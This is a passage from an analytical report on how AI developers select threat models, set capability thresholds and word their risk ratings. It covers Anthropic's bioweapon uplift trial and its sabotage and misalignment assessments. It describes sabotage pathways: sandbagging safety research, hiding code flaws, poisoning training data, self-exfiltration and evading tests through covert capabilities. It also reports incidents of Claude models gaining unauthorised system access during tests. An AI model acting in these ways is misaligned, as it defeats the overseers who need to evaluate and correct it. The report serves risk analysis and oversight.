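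### Anthropic's criteria

In an appendix to its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic sets out criteria that differ from OpenAI's mainly by including likelihood. The first is high potential damage combined with a high likelihood of that damage. The second is a clear role for AI in creating risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions create. This second criterion resembles Hansson's test of alternative causes, because a threat that would be equally plausible without AI fails it.

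Under the third criterion, Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. This helps filter out vivid scenarios with little evidence behind them. But amateurs have very rarely carried out mass-casualty attacks with biological weapons, so the case for including such attacks has to rest on the exception. The historical record can show that these attacks were difficult before AI, but analysts need other evidence, such as tests of models, to find out how much easier AI makes them.

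Anthropic also considers other factors, including whether work on one threat would help with others and whether a threat would arrive with little warning. These factors affected the choice of sabotage, in which an AI model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them or with the organisation's decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic prioritises sabotage partly because working on it provides early experience with problems that the company will need to solve for other risks, so the list is not simply a ranking by size of risk.

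### Where numbers enter the selection

In a footnote to its first criterion, Anthropic mentions expected damages, the same quantity as the expected harm in the earlier examples. The company says it sometimes roughly estimates this quantity and otherwise reasons informally about which threats probably rank high.

Rough estimates can be good enough for ranking threats. Suppose one threat appears to have 1,000 times the expected damages of another, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. In the worst case the first threat is still ten times as large, so the ranking holds. If the first appeared only 20 times as large, the same errors could reverse the ranking. Estimates that are adequate for choosing between two threats may also be far too imprecise to show how large either one is. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to judging risks by expected harm also applies here.

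Anthropic uses a number more directly in its argument about the magnitude of sabotage. Sabotage may do little immediate damage, so its importance depends on how much it raises the chance of a later catastrophe. As an example of a very large increase, Anthropic takes a proportional rise of 50%. If the catastrophe has a probability p without sabotage and would do harm L, then:

- expected harm without sabotage = p × L
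- expected harm with sabotage = 1.5 × p × L
- expected harm added by sabotage = 0.5 × p × L

The added harm is half the expected harm of the catastrophe, whatever p and L are. For example, if p were 2% and L were one million deaths, the expected harm would rise from 20,000 deaths to 30,000. The argument is useful because people who disagree widely about p can still agree on the proportion.

But the calculation assumes that the sabotage takes place. If the probability of sabotage is q, the added expected harm is only q × 0.5 × p × L. With a q of 10%, that is 1,000 deaths, or a twentieth of the original 20,000. Anthropic presents the argument under "Potential magnitude of impact" and discusses likelihood separately, so it doesn't treat the 50% as the size of the risk from sabotage, though a reader who saw that figure by itself might. The 50% is also an illustration, not a measurement of what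 sabotage would do. And if analysts had already included sabotage among the causes of the catastrophe when they estimated p, adding the extra 50% would count it twice.

The separate entry on likelihood describes two cases and gives no probabilities. Anthropic would consider this kind of impact very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed their work. It would consider the impact highly plausible if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. The likelihood would then also depend on whether the models had dangerous goals and how well people monitored them.

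These entries appear under the heading "Threat model", where Anthropic summarises the pathways to harm and discusses their likelihood and magnitude. In this report's terms, such a section contains a threat model and part of a risk estimate, mostly in words. The estimate is only partial because Anthropic considers its models' present abilities and its safeguards in later sections, before it gives an overall rating such as "very low". Anthropic's policy, by contrast, distinguishes specifying a threat model from assessing its risk, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, has separate sections for the threat model and the method of risk assessment. Readers therefore have to check the text under a "Threat model" heading to find out whether Anthropic has estimated a likelihood.

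The word "quantify" also needs careful reading. Anthropic (2026) describes its Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk" on its page about the policy's history, although the overall ratings in the February report are verbal. In its newer framework, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It does so "where appropriate and practicable" with tiers that describe what a model can do or help someone do, rather than how likely harm is.

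Google DeepMind comes closer to a risk estimate in one definition that METR quotes. A model reaches the company's first threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The definition doesn't put a number on that harm. xAI defines catastrophic malicious use events by numerical thresholds for expected deaths and economic damage, according to the Future of Life Institute.

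The Frontier Model Forum says developers generally give few numbers because they lack data. Nuclear engineers can often start from records of how frequently components have failed, whereas AI developers that give figures usually get them from experts. The lack of data explains why a developer might avoid publishing a precise probability, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a rough estimate that the developer has already used to choose its threats.

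### Short lists and unpublished scenarios

Developers give several reasons for concentrating on a few threats. Anthropic thinks that studying a few threats closely will produce more robust safeguards and analyses than covering many thinly, and that some of those safeguards will also work against other threats. It addresses problems such as self-harm, political bias and job losses through other research. OpenAI sets a high bar for including a risk so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. The Frontier Model Forum says that because AI is a general-purpose technology, developers must look for risks across a much wider range of uses than a nuclear engineer does, and so need a way to set priorities.

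These are good reasons for having a short list, but they don't determine what should be on it. Meta's four criteria are close to four of OpenAI's five, yet OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement and Meta's 2025 framework did not. Cyberattacks, an even clearer case, are on the lists of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic's 2025 policy treated them as an emerging risk under evaluation, but the table of thresholds in version 3.4 has no row for them. Anthropic does study the use of its models in cyberattacks, but the February appendix doesn't explain which of the company's criteria cyberattacks fail.

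The Future of Life Institute found gaps of this kind in most of the 2025 frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all described threat modelling or something like it, but none of their frameworks included the specific methods, a list of risk scenarios or the complete risk models. Google DeepMind attributed its choice of threats to "early research" without describing a formal process. xAI had no formal process for identifying risks. Meta, by contrast, included qualitative risk scenarios in its framework. The Institute found no public safety framework for three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

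It also looked at how developers search for dangers not yet on their lists. Meta held workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes and designed new assessments if it found any. Anthropic's policy at the time specified no measures for identifying new areas of risk before a model's release, although the Institute thought the company's adversarial testing and rewards for reporting flaws could help reveal unknown threats. Such testing is probably better at finding new ways to carry out a familiar attack than at finding a new category of catastrophe.

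Anthropic has since answered part of the criticism by requiring each Risk Report to document both its threat models and the criteria for choosing them. The February report describes eight pathways for sabotage, including hidden flaws in code that would help a future misaligned model, and tampering with the data used to train later models. Outsiders can use this list to argue that a pathway is missing or that a safeguard doesn't block one of those listed. However, the appendix on selection contains neither the rough estimates of expected damages nor a list of the threats the company considered and rejected.

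Some secrecy is justified, because a complete scenario for a biological attack would specify the tasks an attacker must perform and where AI could help, which could help an attacker. Anthropic reserves the right to redact material for public safety and requires an outside review in some cases, including when a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research. The risk of helping an attacker is much smaller for the rejected threats, because a developer could name each one and the criterion it failed without describing any steps. Readers could then check whether a serious danger had been left out.

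## Capability thresholds as a substitute for risk estimates

Developers usually decide which safeguards a model needs by setting a capability threshold for each threat and testing whether the model has reached it, rather than by estimating how likely the model is to cause harm. The test scores measure performance on a task, not the probability of harm.

### From a threat model to a score

Anthropic's threat model for known biological weapons concerns individuals or small groups who want to commit mass murder but lack the expertise to make such a weapon. A capable enough AI model could supply some of that expertise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) quotes the matching capability threshold from Anthropic's policy at the time. A model reached this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background obtain, produce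 or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy compared full access to the model with the online resources available in 2023, and assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year.

Nobody can safely run that comparison, because volunteers would have to spend a year trying to build a weapon. Anthropic instead gave people two days to write a plan for acquiring one, and graders scored the plans. A score of 63% means that a plan earned 63% of the available marks, not that it had a 63% chance of working. This approach leaves out much of the threat model. The threshold doesn't cover how many people would attempt an attack or how many they would kill, and the evaluation replaces months of laboratory work with writing.

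### Thresholds for abilities, outcomes and risks

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares capability thresholds with outcome-based thresholds and risk thresholds, both of which are tied more closely to harm. An outcome-based threshold starts from an outcome the developer considers intolerable and describes scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause it. The Forum's example is Meta's framework, which uses threat scenarios.

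| Type of threshold | Example | What a developer has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen | What the model can do |
| Outcome-based | The model enables a small group with little skill to carry out complex laboratory procedures consistently | Whether the model makes a specified scenario possible, and how much it contributes |
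| Risk | The model raises the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points | How likely the harm is, with and without the model |

Some regulators also use compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. This amount is easy to measure, but the Forum recommends the thresholds only as an initial filter, because a small model can be more dangerous than a large one.

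The Forum regards capability thresholds as a compromise. They relate more closely to risk than compute thresholds do, and they are easier to measure than risk thresholds. By May 2025, six of the Forum's member companies had adopted variations on the same biology threshold, which a model reaches if it significantly helps people with limited expertise create biological threats.

The companies agree only loosely, because they qualify the help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without defining those words. They also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Amazon compares it with the research and tools publicly available now. If the baseline moves with the technology, each new model may add little danger beyond the previous one even as the total danger grows. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but the Forum thinks it may become too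 inflexible as the world changes.

### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define those thresholds by what a model can do. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) thought it unclear whether the resulting capability thresholds kept risk acceptable. They found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and gave little attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, for instance if the people who would misuse the capability have no access to the model.

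One proposal is that a company first define a risk threshold, then map the pathways from the model to harm to find the level of capability at which the risk would become unacceptable. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company relies mainly on it when deciding what to release.

In the earlier extortion example, 100 groups succeed in 1% of their attempts and cause $100 million of expected harm a year. Suppose a regulator decides that a new model may add no more than $300 million a year to that harm. The total may then reach $400 million, which corresponds to a success rate of 4%. A model would cross the capability threshold if it could more than quadruple the groups' success rate.

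If there were 1,000 groups, the expected harm without the model would already be $1 billion a year. The same risk threshold would allow the success rate to rise only from 1% to 1.3%. In general, if B is the expected harm without the model, T is the increase that the regulator permits, and the model affects only the success rate, the largest acceptable uplift is:

1 + T / B

A limit on uplift depends on assumptions about the attackers, even when those assumptions are not stated with the published figure. For a related reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in risk in absolute terms rather than as proportions. A 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would cause many more deaths than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people to begin with.

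They acknowledge that the risk estimates their proposal requires are unreliable, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. For example, a company might keep a capability threshold that seems too lax given the risk estimate because it has good reasons to distrust that estimate, or crossing a risk threshold might oblige the company to notify its board. If estimates improve, risk thresholds could have more influence on decisions.

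Even with reliable risk estimates, developers would still have to decide how much risk to accept. American aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. AI companies that don't set such a limit still accept some risk whenever they release a model, but outsiders can't check how much.

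### Anthropic's uplift trial and the figure of 2.8

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report includes results from a 2025 trial on planning a biological attack. The company ran the trial on Claude Opus 4 and did not repeat it for Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covers. According to the system card for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic recruited outside participants in groups of eight to ten and gave them up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. Other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards, so that refusals would not hide its capabilities. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the key steps.

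On average, the controls scored 25%, users of Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, and users of the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%. Anthropic defines uplift as the ratio of the model users' average score to the controls' average score. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, below the company's threshold of 2.8.

The result was close to the threshold. If the controls had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been exactly 2.8, the threshold value. Anthropic gives both the control and the Opus 4 averages as plus or minus 13 percentage points. If that is the spread among individuals, the average of a group of nine has a standard error of about 4 points, which is more than the 2.5-point difference. If it is the uncertainty in the average, the result is even less certain.

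The figure also depends on the grading. In early 2025, Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude 4 system card gives 1.53 for the same model under an updated version of Deloitte's marking scheme.

Anthropic concluded that 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for its stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the policy required these safeguards both when a model reached a threshold and when the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic described the decision as "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

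Among the documents that describe these trials, the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the first to give the 2.8 figure. Anthropic attributes it there to "threat analysis", which suggested that an uplift of 2.8 or less in a "real-world" trial would keep risk at an acceptable level, while 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The company says that its best estimates of how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift rely on a probabilistic model. But neither card's account of the trial includes the calculation, the level of risk that Anthropic considered acceptable, or the number of attackers it assumed, so readers can't check whatever risk estimate produced the figure.

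If a model really multiplied attackers' success rate by 2.8 and changed nothing else, then by the formula above it would add 1.8 times the expected harm that existed without it. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on how large the original harm was.

Anthropic also applied a limit meant for real attacks to a two-day trial in which participants only wrote plans. It considered this conservative because a real attack also requires things like hands-on laboratory skill, access to materials and persistence. That is reasonable if a model helps more with planning than with the work that follows. However, Anthropic expects a non-expert attacker to need guidance over weeks or months, and the trial couldn't measure help with problems that arise only in the laboratory.

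A ratio of scores also has a maximum, which depends on the control group's score. The controls in this trial scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced only a fourfold uplift, below the fivefold uplift that Anthropic associates with significant additional risk. The company gives a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative criterion, which seems to correspond to the 80% average score it had earlier set as a sign of dangerous capability.

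Every participant also made critical errors. Suppose a plan has ten essential steps and the graders give equal marks for each. With nine correct steps and one fatal mistake, it would score 90% and still fail. The average score can therefore rise a lot before the chance of success rises at all. But a real attacker might discover a mistake and correct it, so a critical error in a two-day plan doesn't show that the attacker would fail.

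To estimate harm from the 2.53 figure, an analyst would need to know how better plans change the success rate, how many people would try, how many would get past the model's safeguards, and how many people a successful attack would kill. Anthropic acknowledges much of this gap in the Risk Report, where it mentions uncertainty about attackers' skills and disagreement among experts over how much practical knowledge matters.

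Even this limited evidence is unusual. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic. In explaining its approach, Anthropic argues that a quiz cannot show whether a model's knowledge is useful in practice, and that the model should be compared with the most accessible alternative, the internet.

### The research suite and the staff survey

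Another threat model in the Anthropic report concerns AI that automates research and development. Very rapid progress could upset the balance of power between countries, or give a misaligned model access to dangerous technology. Anthropic uses AI research as an early proxy because it understands that field best. It compares Claude Opus 4.6 with an entry-level researcher.

One piece of evidence is a suite of automated tests based on training materials and scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers have worked on. Anthropic would have taken a score below 0.6, the "rule-out" line, as evidence that a model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The suite's designer set this line by judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

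A score above a rule-out threshold doesn't prove that a model has the capability in question. Anthropic wrote of an earlier set of research tasks in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card that a model that fails most of them is unlikely to accelerate research greatly, but a model that succeeds may still lack other abilities that research requires. After a score of 0.613, the suite could no longer rule out the capability, so Anthropic needed other evidence.

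The developer surveyed 16 members of its technical staff. None thought it more than 50% likely that, within three months, better tools and supporting software could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. They said the model could not manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities.

This result comes closest of the three to a probability, but it is the probability that the model can replace a researcher. It also gives only an upper limit for each person, since someone who put the chance at 5% and someone who put it at 45% would both have answered no. With only 16 participants, the sample is small enough that if 17% of all staff would have said yes, a random selection would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. Anthropic instead selected participants from several roles to get a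 more representative range of views, and some of them had used earlier versions of the model.

The staff also estimated how much the model increased their productivity, with answers ranging from 30% to 700% and a median of 100%. Doubling their output could speed up AI research even if the model replaced nobody, so a threshold based on replacement may miss some routes to rapid progress.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was still far from automating all of the company's AI research, though it conceded that this was becoming harder to show with concrete tests. To turn this conclusion into a risk estimate, analysts would have to judge how soon automation might follow, how much it would speed up research, and how likely the faster progress would be to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has no agreed figure for the likelihood of such a catastrophe.

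### xAI's limits on benchmark scores

xAI uses scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, as limits. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) connects risk scenarios to the model behaviours they involve. For a terrorist group to get help with making chemical weapons, for example, a model would need advanced scientific knowledge. A scenario in which an AI system copies its own weights to an outside computer involves different behaviours.

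A benchmark limit can restrict what a model knows, for example by capping its correct answers to chemistry questions, or what it does with its safeguards in place, by capping how often it answers dangerous requests. A very knowledgeable model can pass the second kind of limit if it refuses reliably. That kind is closer to measuring what ordinary users could obtain, but it offers little protection if someone steals the weights and removes the safeguards.

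A low score on such a test can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model answers one dangerous request in 50. If each attempt were independent, someone who rephrased the request 50 times would have about a 64% chance of getting an answer. To estimate how the limit affects the probability of an attack, the developer would need to know how persistent attackers are and how useful one answer is to them.

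### What capability thresholds make easier, and what they omit

The main advantage of capability thresholds is that developers can test whether a model reaches them before release. They don't have to forecast how many criminals or terrorists will want to use the model, which governments are more likely to know. Koessler and colleagues consider the results of model evaluations much less uncertain than risk estimates. A developer can also decide in advance which safeguards a result will trigger, which makes it harder to find reasons to ignore the result later.

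Risk thresholds could tempt companies to underestimate risk, since a company can release a model only if its estimated risk is low, and uncertain assumptions leave plenty of room for low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or that companies have separate assessors judge separate steps of an attack. Capability tests don't remove the problem entirely, since a company can still set a threshold that is easy to stay below or make little effort to bring out a model's full abilities.

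Capability thresholds have disadvantages because the tests leave out other factors that affect risk. Two models with the same score pose different risks if one is available to a hundred vetted scientists and the other to the whole world. Anthropic blocks dangerous biological requests with automated filters, but its February report says that one life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions for its staff. The uplift score is the same whether the company uses ten exemptions or all 10,000. It also stays the same if governments improve their screening of orders for dangerous materials, or if a new terrorist group begins looking for help.

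Separate thresholds can also miss combinations of abilities. Suppose an attack requires five steps, and an attacker who has completed the previous steps has a 10% chance of completing the next. The chance of completing all five is 1 in 100,000. A model that doubled the chance at every step would stay below an uplift limit of 2.8 for each step, but would raise the overall chance 32-fold, to 1 in 3,125.

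Testing abilities together can also reveal that a model is less dangerous than separate results suggest. In one evaluation in the Claude 4 system card, models had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and evade screening by companies that sell DNA. Anthropic found that every model could do one or the other, but none could do both with the same design. The Frontier Model Forum recommends judging biological capabilities together and drawing on several kinds of evidence, though it says the right combination remains unclear.

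A threshold is also least informative about the models furthest beyond it. Anthropic reserves its expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, where the choice of safeguards is in doubt, and automatically gives more capable models the stronger safeguards. This is an efficient way to choose between two levels of protection. But once a model has crossed the threshold, a higher score doesn't show whether the protection is sufficient, so the developer has to argue about the remaining risk directly.

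## Risk ratings expressed in words in Anthropic's Risk Reports

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic argues its case about the remaining risk and gives each threat model an overall rating in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a report every three to six months. The first came out in February 2026 and the second on 14 August. The August report was still the latest in early October, and the next is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027.

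The August report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July. They included Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, "Model 2", which Anthropic uses internally and doesn't plan to release.

### What changed between February and August

| Threat model | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
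| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (corrected to low in August) | Low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low but not negligible |

The August column is based on the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, which gives a single rating for both kinds of weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the correction to the February rating.

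The change for automated research is less clear than the table suggests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on ai.rud.is, describes this rating as unchanged at "low", although the February table has "very low". Anthropic may have revised the rating in between, or the post may follow a sentence below the February table in which Anthropic summarises three ratings of "very low" and one of "low" by calling the risks "low" for all its threat models.

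A rating can also stay the same while the evidence changes. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups developing novel weapons. By August, according to The Next Web, it thought its models might provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers. Anthropic rated the risk "low" both times. Better safeguards could have offset the models' greater ability, but readers can't tell from the rating whether they did.

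The sabotage rating goes back even further. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words in February for a newer, more capable model. The risk could have doubled or halved in the meantime and still fit that description.

### How Anthropic reached "very low" for sabotage

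Anthropic begins its February argument about sabotage by claiming that its training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals, that its tests found no such goals in Claude Opus 4.6, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. It also claims that the model is too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm while the company's safeguards are in place.

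Anthropic then applies these findings to eight pathways. A model could put too little effort into safety research, sabotage selected parts of it, hide flaws in code for later models to exploit, poison later models' training data, copy itself to outside computers, run undetected inside the company, undermine research at other AI developers, or undermine decisions in major governments. For each pathway, Anthropic judges how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the actions would be. It also grades the factors that make harm less likely as weak, moderate or strong.

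When a model puts too little effort into safety research, for example, each action is simple but the model has to repeat it very often. Anthropic counts the model's apparent lack of dangerous goals as a strong protection against this pathway, and monitoring as a weak one. When a model runs undetected inside the company, the lack of dangerous goals counts as a moderate protection and monitoring again as a weak one. The summary table has no rating for a pathway as a whole and no rule for combining the grades. Readers therefore can't work out how the grades lead to "very low but not negligible", or which pathway contributes most to the risk.

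Anthropic says that its prior expectations, alignment tests, safeguards and findings about capabilities are all "load-bearing" for most pathways, so a substantial change in any one of them could increase the risk substantially. If a reader is 95% confident in each of the four and treats them as independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. That leaves about a 19% chance that at least one is wrong.

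Anthropic also applies the same rating to the marginal risk that its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and to the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. If ten developers each independently have a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is about 3%. "Very low" can describe both figures only if it covers a wide range of probabilities.

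### Why misalignment moved from "very low" to "low"

According to The Next Web, Anthropic attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". These probably include three incidents that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic maintained that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain.

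A rating could state the probability of a catastrophe, or it could state how much confidence Anthropic has in its argument that a catastrophe is unlikely. These are related, because anyone who doubts the argument should consider a catastrophe more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 0.1% if the argument is sound and 5% if it isn't. A person who is 98% confident in the argument should put the risk at:

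0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.2%

If the incidents reduce that confidence to 80%, the risk becomes:

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 5% ≈ 1.1%

If "very low" means less than 1% and "low" means 1% to 10%, the rating rises even though the person hasn't rejected any step of the argument. Hansson recommends the same reasoning to people who doubt experts' figures. On this interpretation, Anthropic's rating is a probability that allows for mistakes in the analysis, and raising it was reasonable.

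Anthropic treats uncertainty inconsistently across its ratings. Doubt about the misalignment argument changed the rating itself. But for novel weapons in February, Anthropic left the rating at "low" and mentioned "substantial uncertainty" alongside it, and for automated research in August, it reported reduced confidence separately from the rating. A reader who sees "low" therefore can't tell whether Anthropic has already allowed for the chance that its analysis is wrong.

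The source of a risk estimate affects what Anthropic should do next. If a risk of 1.1% comes from a known weakness, Anthropic needs to fix the weakness. If it comes mostly from a 20% chance that the argument is unsound, as in the example, Anthropic can also learn a lot by testing the argument, although the results might increase the estimate.

People also attach different numbers to the same word. thezvi doesn't think "very low", "low" or "medium" has a strict definition. He considered "very low" misleading in its ordinary sense and was inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium". Anthropic's senior staff also disagreed among themselves. The company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal records and asked it to review a draft of the report. The model wrote in its review, quoted by The Next Web, that the decision to raise the rating was "genuinely contested inside the company".

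Some of these disagreements may be about the size of the risk, and others only about which word describes it. For example, two people who both put the chance of a catastrophe at 3% could disagree about whether to call it "low" or "medium". People who agree on the word "low" may also have estimates that differ by a factor of ten. Publishing a range of numbers for each word would let readers tell these cases apart.

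### The August breakdown of expected harm

In August, Anthropic made its misalignment argument more formal, defining the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards fail to prevent. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, which describes how Anthropic's models should behave. Honest mistakes don't count, although the February definition of sabotage included inadvertent harm.

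Anthropic divides the total into three parts:

total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + deliberately engineered risk

Covered risk comes from misalignment that emerges naturally and does harm through one of the eight pathways. Uncovered risk comes from misalignment that also emerges naturally but does harm in some other way. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI system introduced on purpose, for example by tampering with training data.

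Anthropic then divides covered risk by the kind of misalignment:

covered risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

Known misalignment is misalignment that Anthropic already has reason to think exists. Pervasive misalignment occurs across a broad range of inputs, so the company would expect to notice it during training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment occurs only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The latter two classes are unknown misalignment, and they include only severe misalignment, meaning misalignment that could contribute to one of the pathways.

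The risk from each class is a product:

probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic gives most of these terms a rating in words:

| Class of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Effect of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low | Likely to prevent catastrophic harm |
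| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat likely to prevent it |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, for probability and harm together | Included in the rating for probability | Likely to prevent it |

Anthropic thinks known misalignment poses little catastrophic risk because its models mostly misbehave while trying to complete a task, not to pursue goals of their own. It thinks pervasive misalignment is very unlikely because earlier models with similar training haven't shown it. It is less confident about context-dependent misalignment, which appears more rarely. It trusts safeguards mainly because a model would probably have to misbehave many times to cause a catastrophe, and staff would probably catch it at least once.

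thezvi points out that these equations are accounting identities. They are true by definition, and nobody knows how to measure the terms. But the breakdown does help readers to locate their disagreements. thezvi largely accepts that known misalignment does little catastrophic harm at present and that pervasive misalignment is unlikely. He rejects the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to work against pervasive misalignment, because such misalignment would already have escaped the company's notice.

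He also rejects the claim that eight pathways are enough, which Anthropic needs to show that uncovered risk is low. In thezvi's view, success against the eight would be evidence about other dangers only if Anthropic had not designed its defences with those eight in mind. A student who has practised eight exam questions may answer all of them correctly and still fail on a ninth. The comparison seems fair for defences aimed at a particular pathway, but a general safeguard, such as limiting what a model can access, could also help against pathways that nobody has listed.

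### Putting numbers on the words

One of the terms is an amount of harm, not a probability. To multiply the terms, analysts could measure harm as a percentage of some reference catastrophe, such as one that kills a million people. An expected harm of 1% would then be 10,000 deaths.

If "low" means 1% to 10%, the product of three low terms could be as small as:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or as large as:

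0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001

Expected deaths range from 1 to 1,000. Each word covers only a factor of ten, but multiplying the values compounds the uncertainty.

Anthropic's ratings aren't all "low", so calculating covered risk requires a few more invented ranges. Here, "very low" means 0.1% to 1% and "high" means 50% to 100%. Safeguards that are "likely" to work are assumed to let through 1% to 10% of the harm, and those that are "somewhat likely" to work, 20% to 50%. The harm from pervasive misalignment has no rating and is assumed to be 10% to 100% of the reference catastrophe.

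| Class of misalignment | Lowest product | Highest product |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.005% | 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |
| Pervasive | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002% | 0.01 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5% |
| Context-dependent | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |
| Covered risk (sum) | 0.017% | 2.5% |

The highest total, which counts as "low", is almost 150 times the lowest, which falls below the range for "very low". The result also depends on how one reads "likely". If safeguards that are likely to work stop only 70% of the harm, the highest products for known and context-dependent misalignment triple to 3% each.

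Covered risk is also only part of the total, and Anthropic rates uncovered and engineered risk "low" as well. If "low" means the same thing there, each adds between 1% and 10%, so the total is at least 2%. thezvi similarly notes that the rating for engineered risk alone prevents the total from being lower than "low". A total that high is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that its arguments probably still support "very low", unless that view concerns only covered risk or the company uses "low" more loosely for the other parts.

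With these numbers, most of the total comes from uncovered and engineered risk, even though Anthropic argues in most detail about covered risk. The real proportions could be very different. But if a company can support only a rating of "low" for the risk from the cases it leaves out, further work on the cases it includes can't reduce the total much.

### When several terms depend on one assumption

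Many of Anthropic's ratings depend on what it calls Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A covert capability is the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on to evaluate and control a model. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

The claim matters because much of the evidence consists of not having found something. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned. If tests would detect such misalignment 95% of the time and never raise a false alarm, then a clean result reduces the chance to:

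(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 0.3%

If a model with covert capabilities could get through the same tests 80% of the time, the result would be:

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95) ≈ 4%

The tests and their results are identical, but the conclusion changes from "very low" to "low" on the ranges above. Anthropic supports Claim 1 with evidence that its models are poor at reasoning without leaving a readable trace and at disguising their actions. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he notes that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise.

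A shared assumption also affects the multiplication. Suppose three terms are each 5% if Claim 1 holds and 50% if it fails, and that it has a 90% chance of holding. An analyst who rates each term separately would give it the average value:

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%

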